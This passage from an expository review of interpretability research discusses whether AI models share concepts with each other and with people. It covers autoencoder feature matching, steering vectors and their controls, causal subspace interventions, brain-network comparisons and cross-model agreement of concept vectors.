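| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |

Training for one kind of match didn't reliably produce the other, so showing that one network's activations can predict another's doesn't show that their features match. But the zero in the first row isn't evidence against shared features, because separately trained autoencoders list their features in arbitrary order. Feature 12 in one would match feature 12 in the other only by chance.

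Training the autoencoders also required information about which activations came from the same photograph. Training them only to match the overall distributions gave a consistency score of 0. Adding the correct pairings for 1% of the data raised it to 0.795, with a translation score of 0.732.

Dhimoila and colleagues tested whether the matches made sense to people. They showed participants the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model and asked which of two other sets of images belonged to its counterpart in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for those with poor ones. This validates the score, but it doesn't show that people use these features themselves.

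Comparing a model with people is harder because researchers can't run an autoencoder on someone's concepts. They can instead use dimensions fitted to people's similarity choices, as in the comparison with VGG-16. In that comparison, the network's animal dimension also gave high values to cages and mesh, which counts against a shared feature even if the human and network dimensions deserve the same name.

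A good match still leaves some doubt about whether the concepts are shared. Autoencoders trained to agree are more likely to match, so a fair test needs items left out of training. Two features can match on every photograph in a collection but differ on photographs of something new. A network may also encode a feature without using it.

### Changing the representation

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and observing what the model does. Suppose a model encodes whether something is alive, and a researcher changes its activations for "truck" to give this feature the value it has for "dog". If the model uses the feature as people do, it should now predict that the truck needs food and can die, but its predictions about the truck's weight and price should change little. If only the choice between "who" and "which" changes, the feature is probably closer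 to a rule of grammar than to the human concept of life.

The most common intervention is steering, which adds a vector v to the activations h while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, did this for over a thousand pairs of opposite concepts, such as hardiness and helplessness. Two AI models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. The vector for a pair is the difference between a model's average activations for the two sets of stories.

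Three models then answered 24 neutral prompts for each of 1,035 pairs, with their answers steered toward one side or the other. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was and how fluent it was. The combined score, also out of 2, averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 at each model's best setting. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a post about whether people can improve their economic circumstances. The unsteered post was optimistic about hard work, but the one steered toward helplessness described people as stuck.

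The vectors clearly affect what the models write, partly by changing their vocabulary. In a test with 20 of the pairs, words typical of the target concept rose from 1.87% of the output to 3.99% at the highest strength. But pairs with a larger increase in these words had only somewhat higher steering scores (a correlation of 0.36), so the scores reflect more than word counts.

A steering experiment needs controls too. *Rewriting or Reweighting* (2026) compares each vector with random directions, with its opposite, and with equally large vectors unrelated to the behavior. It also varies the steering strength, because a real effect should grow or shrink consistently as the strength changes. If a random vector makes a model sound just as helpless, the experiment provides no evidence about the concept.

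Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. If some direction u has no effect on later layers, then adding v or v + u has the same effect on the output, even though the two vectors point in different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for small changes. They also test two models on five traits, such as formality, using two methods to find a vector for each trait.

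The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the output never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions and still had nearly the same measured effect. Two vectors that both do very little would also look equivalent, so the comparison is convincing only where each vector changes the trait on its own.

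Steering can also fail when a model contains information about a concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied five kinds of factual concepts in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The layer contained information about all five, but not in a form that fed directly into the output, so steering had no effect. A researcher who relied on steering alone might have wrongly concluded that the concepts were absent.

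Causal subspace tests are more precise, because they replace the value of a feature instead of pushing the activations in one direction. For the dog and the truck, the new activation vector is

h′ = h(truck) + RRᵀ(h(dog) − h(truck))

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that are supposed to encode life. Everything outside those directions stays as it was for the truck. A method called distributed alignment search finds R by adjusting it until the replacements change the model's answers as a hypothesis predicts. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tries new pairs of inputs and counts how often the prediction is correct, which gives the interchange intervention accuracy.

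These tests can reveal differences that distances would miss. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which defines its hypotheses this way, concludes that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition. Months form a cycle, so a model might well place them around a circle, as many people would. But that arrangement wouldn't show whether the model steps around the circle or adds two numbers and converts the result back into a month.

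Interventions can also create activations that never occur naturally. For example, if the natural activations for a concept fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found unnatural activations with three popular intervention methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

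Unnatural activations are harmless if later layers ignore how they differ from natural ones. But Grant and colleagues built examples in which unnatural activations switched on a pathway the network doesn't normally use, so the network gave the predicted answer for the wrong reason. They reduced the problem by penalizing unnatural activations during the search, and the penalty didn't lower accuracy in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

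Even a flawless intervention only shows how the model uses a feature. To support a claim of shared use, researchers also need to know how people use the same information. They could tell people that an unfamiliar object is alive, record what they conclude about it, and compare those conclusions with how the intervention changes the model's answers.

In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain*, Grujičić and Illari discuss two studies that connected networks and brains more directly. In one, from 2022, Sexton and Love replaced a layer of an image-recognition network with brain recordings, after translating the recordings into the network's format. They reasoned that if a brain area does the same job as the layer, the network should still recognize the object. All the visual areas they tested corresponded best to late layers, whereas previous comparisons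 had matched early visual areas with early layers.

In the other study, Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that made chosen neurons in monkeys respond beyond their usual maximum. Their method kept the traditional matching of early brain areas to early network layers. Both interventions worked, but they support different accounts of which part of the network corresponds to which part of the brain. Grujičić and Illari conclude that such studies have improved prediction and control but have not yet explained how the brain recognizes objects.

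### When concept vectors from several models agree

Researchers who interpret AI models increasingly use vectors like those of Scherbakov and colleagues to monitor or steer concepts such as deception. They would save a lot of work if results from one model applied to others.

Scherbakov and colleagues compared 1,036 concept vectors across Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it. Within each model, they calculated each concept's cosine similarity to the other 1,035, then correlated these lists between models. The median correlation was 0.987. They conclude that for broad questions about which concepts are close together, one of these models can be used in place of the others without cross-model validation.

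The models largely agree on the smaller directions as well as the few largest ones. In Qwen, six directions hold 64% of the vectors' total squared length. By the squared-variance rule, those six account for roughly 90% of the variation in the similarities. If the models agreed only on them, the correlation would be about 0.9, but it is 0.987.

A researcher may conclude that these three models, given the same stories, arrange the contrasts between those stories in nearly the same way. Other models of the same size and type probably do too, though three models is a small sample.

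It's less clear what produces the agreement. All three models processed the same stories, and the wording differs a lot between the two sides of a pair. A classifier based only on words and two-word phrases told the sides apart almost perfectly (median score 0.986, where guessing gives 0.5). Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten pairs, and most of the vectors barely changed. But a story about cruelty differs from one about compassion in far more than 60 words. A natural baseline would be to calculate similarities between concepts from the words alone and see how closely they match the models' similarities, as Hollowell did with static embeddings for emotions.

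Similar geometry also didn't mean similar effects on the output. Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 20 words that each concept's vector most strongly promotes in each model. On average, two models' lists for the same concept shared only 2.8% of their words, though this is well above chance. Many entries were word fragments or came from other languages, but even among English words the overlap was only 5.5%. Concepts with more similar geometry didn't have more words in common. A safety monitor or steering method therefore needs validation when it is moved from one model to another.

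None of this is evidence about people, because the 0.987 was calculated without any human judgments. The three models may agree because they learned from overlapping collections of text, have similar architectures and processed the same AI-written stories. If those stories portray compassion mainly as speaking gently, all three models may place compassion close to politeness and agree with each other, even if people would place it closer to self-sacrifice.

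Checking whether a model shares human concepts requires human data. In Qwen, the contrast between warmth and coldness is closer to the one between empathy and indifference (a cosine similarity of 0.94) than to the one between care and harm (0.85). Researchers could ask people which of those two contrasts is more similar to the one between warmth and coldness, and repeat this for a few thousand other combinations. They should include many combinations from within the same family of concepts, since nearly any system can separate unrelated concepts such as kindness and computer programming.

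### When geometry is enough

Some researchers don't need shared concepts. Someone who wants to predict which pictures people will find similar can use whichever model predicts best, whatever features it relies on. In another practical example, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that a measurement on Gemma predicted how well steering would work for different concepts in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88.

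The same is true of transferring a probe, a classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. A probe trained on one model may work on another if a researcher can translate one model's activations into the other's. The translation has to be good, but the features don't have to match one by one. The results of Dhimoila and colleagues suggest that a small amount of paired data can be enough to learn the translation.

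This objection is right about prediction, but predicting people's choices well isn't evidence of shared features. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, the correlations between different networks' distances were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before the researchers fitted the networks to people's choices, and much higher afterward. Fitting improved the networks' predictions partly by removing the differences between the networks.

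In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a tool for predicting brain activity from a model of how the brain works. They compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos, and found that very different models matched a given brain area about equally well. They then checked how each model's match varied across all the other visual areas. This pattern was very consistent from person to person, but models with equally good scores differed in it, and none matched the human pattern as well as people matched each other.

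Even for prediction, geometric similarity is enough only when the new items resemble the old ones. Suppose a probe meant to detect living things actually detects the color brown. It will correctly separate brown animals from red vehicles, even after transfer to another model with the same geometry, but it will classify a brown van as living.
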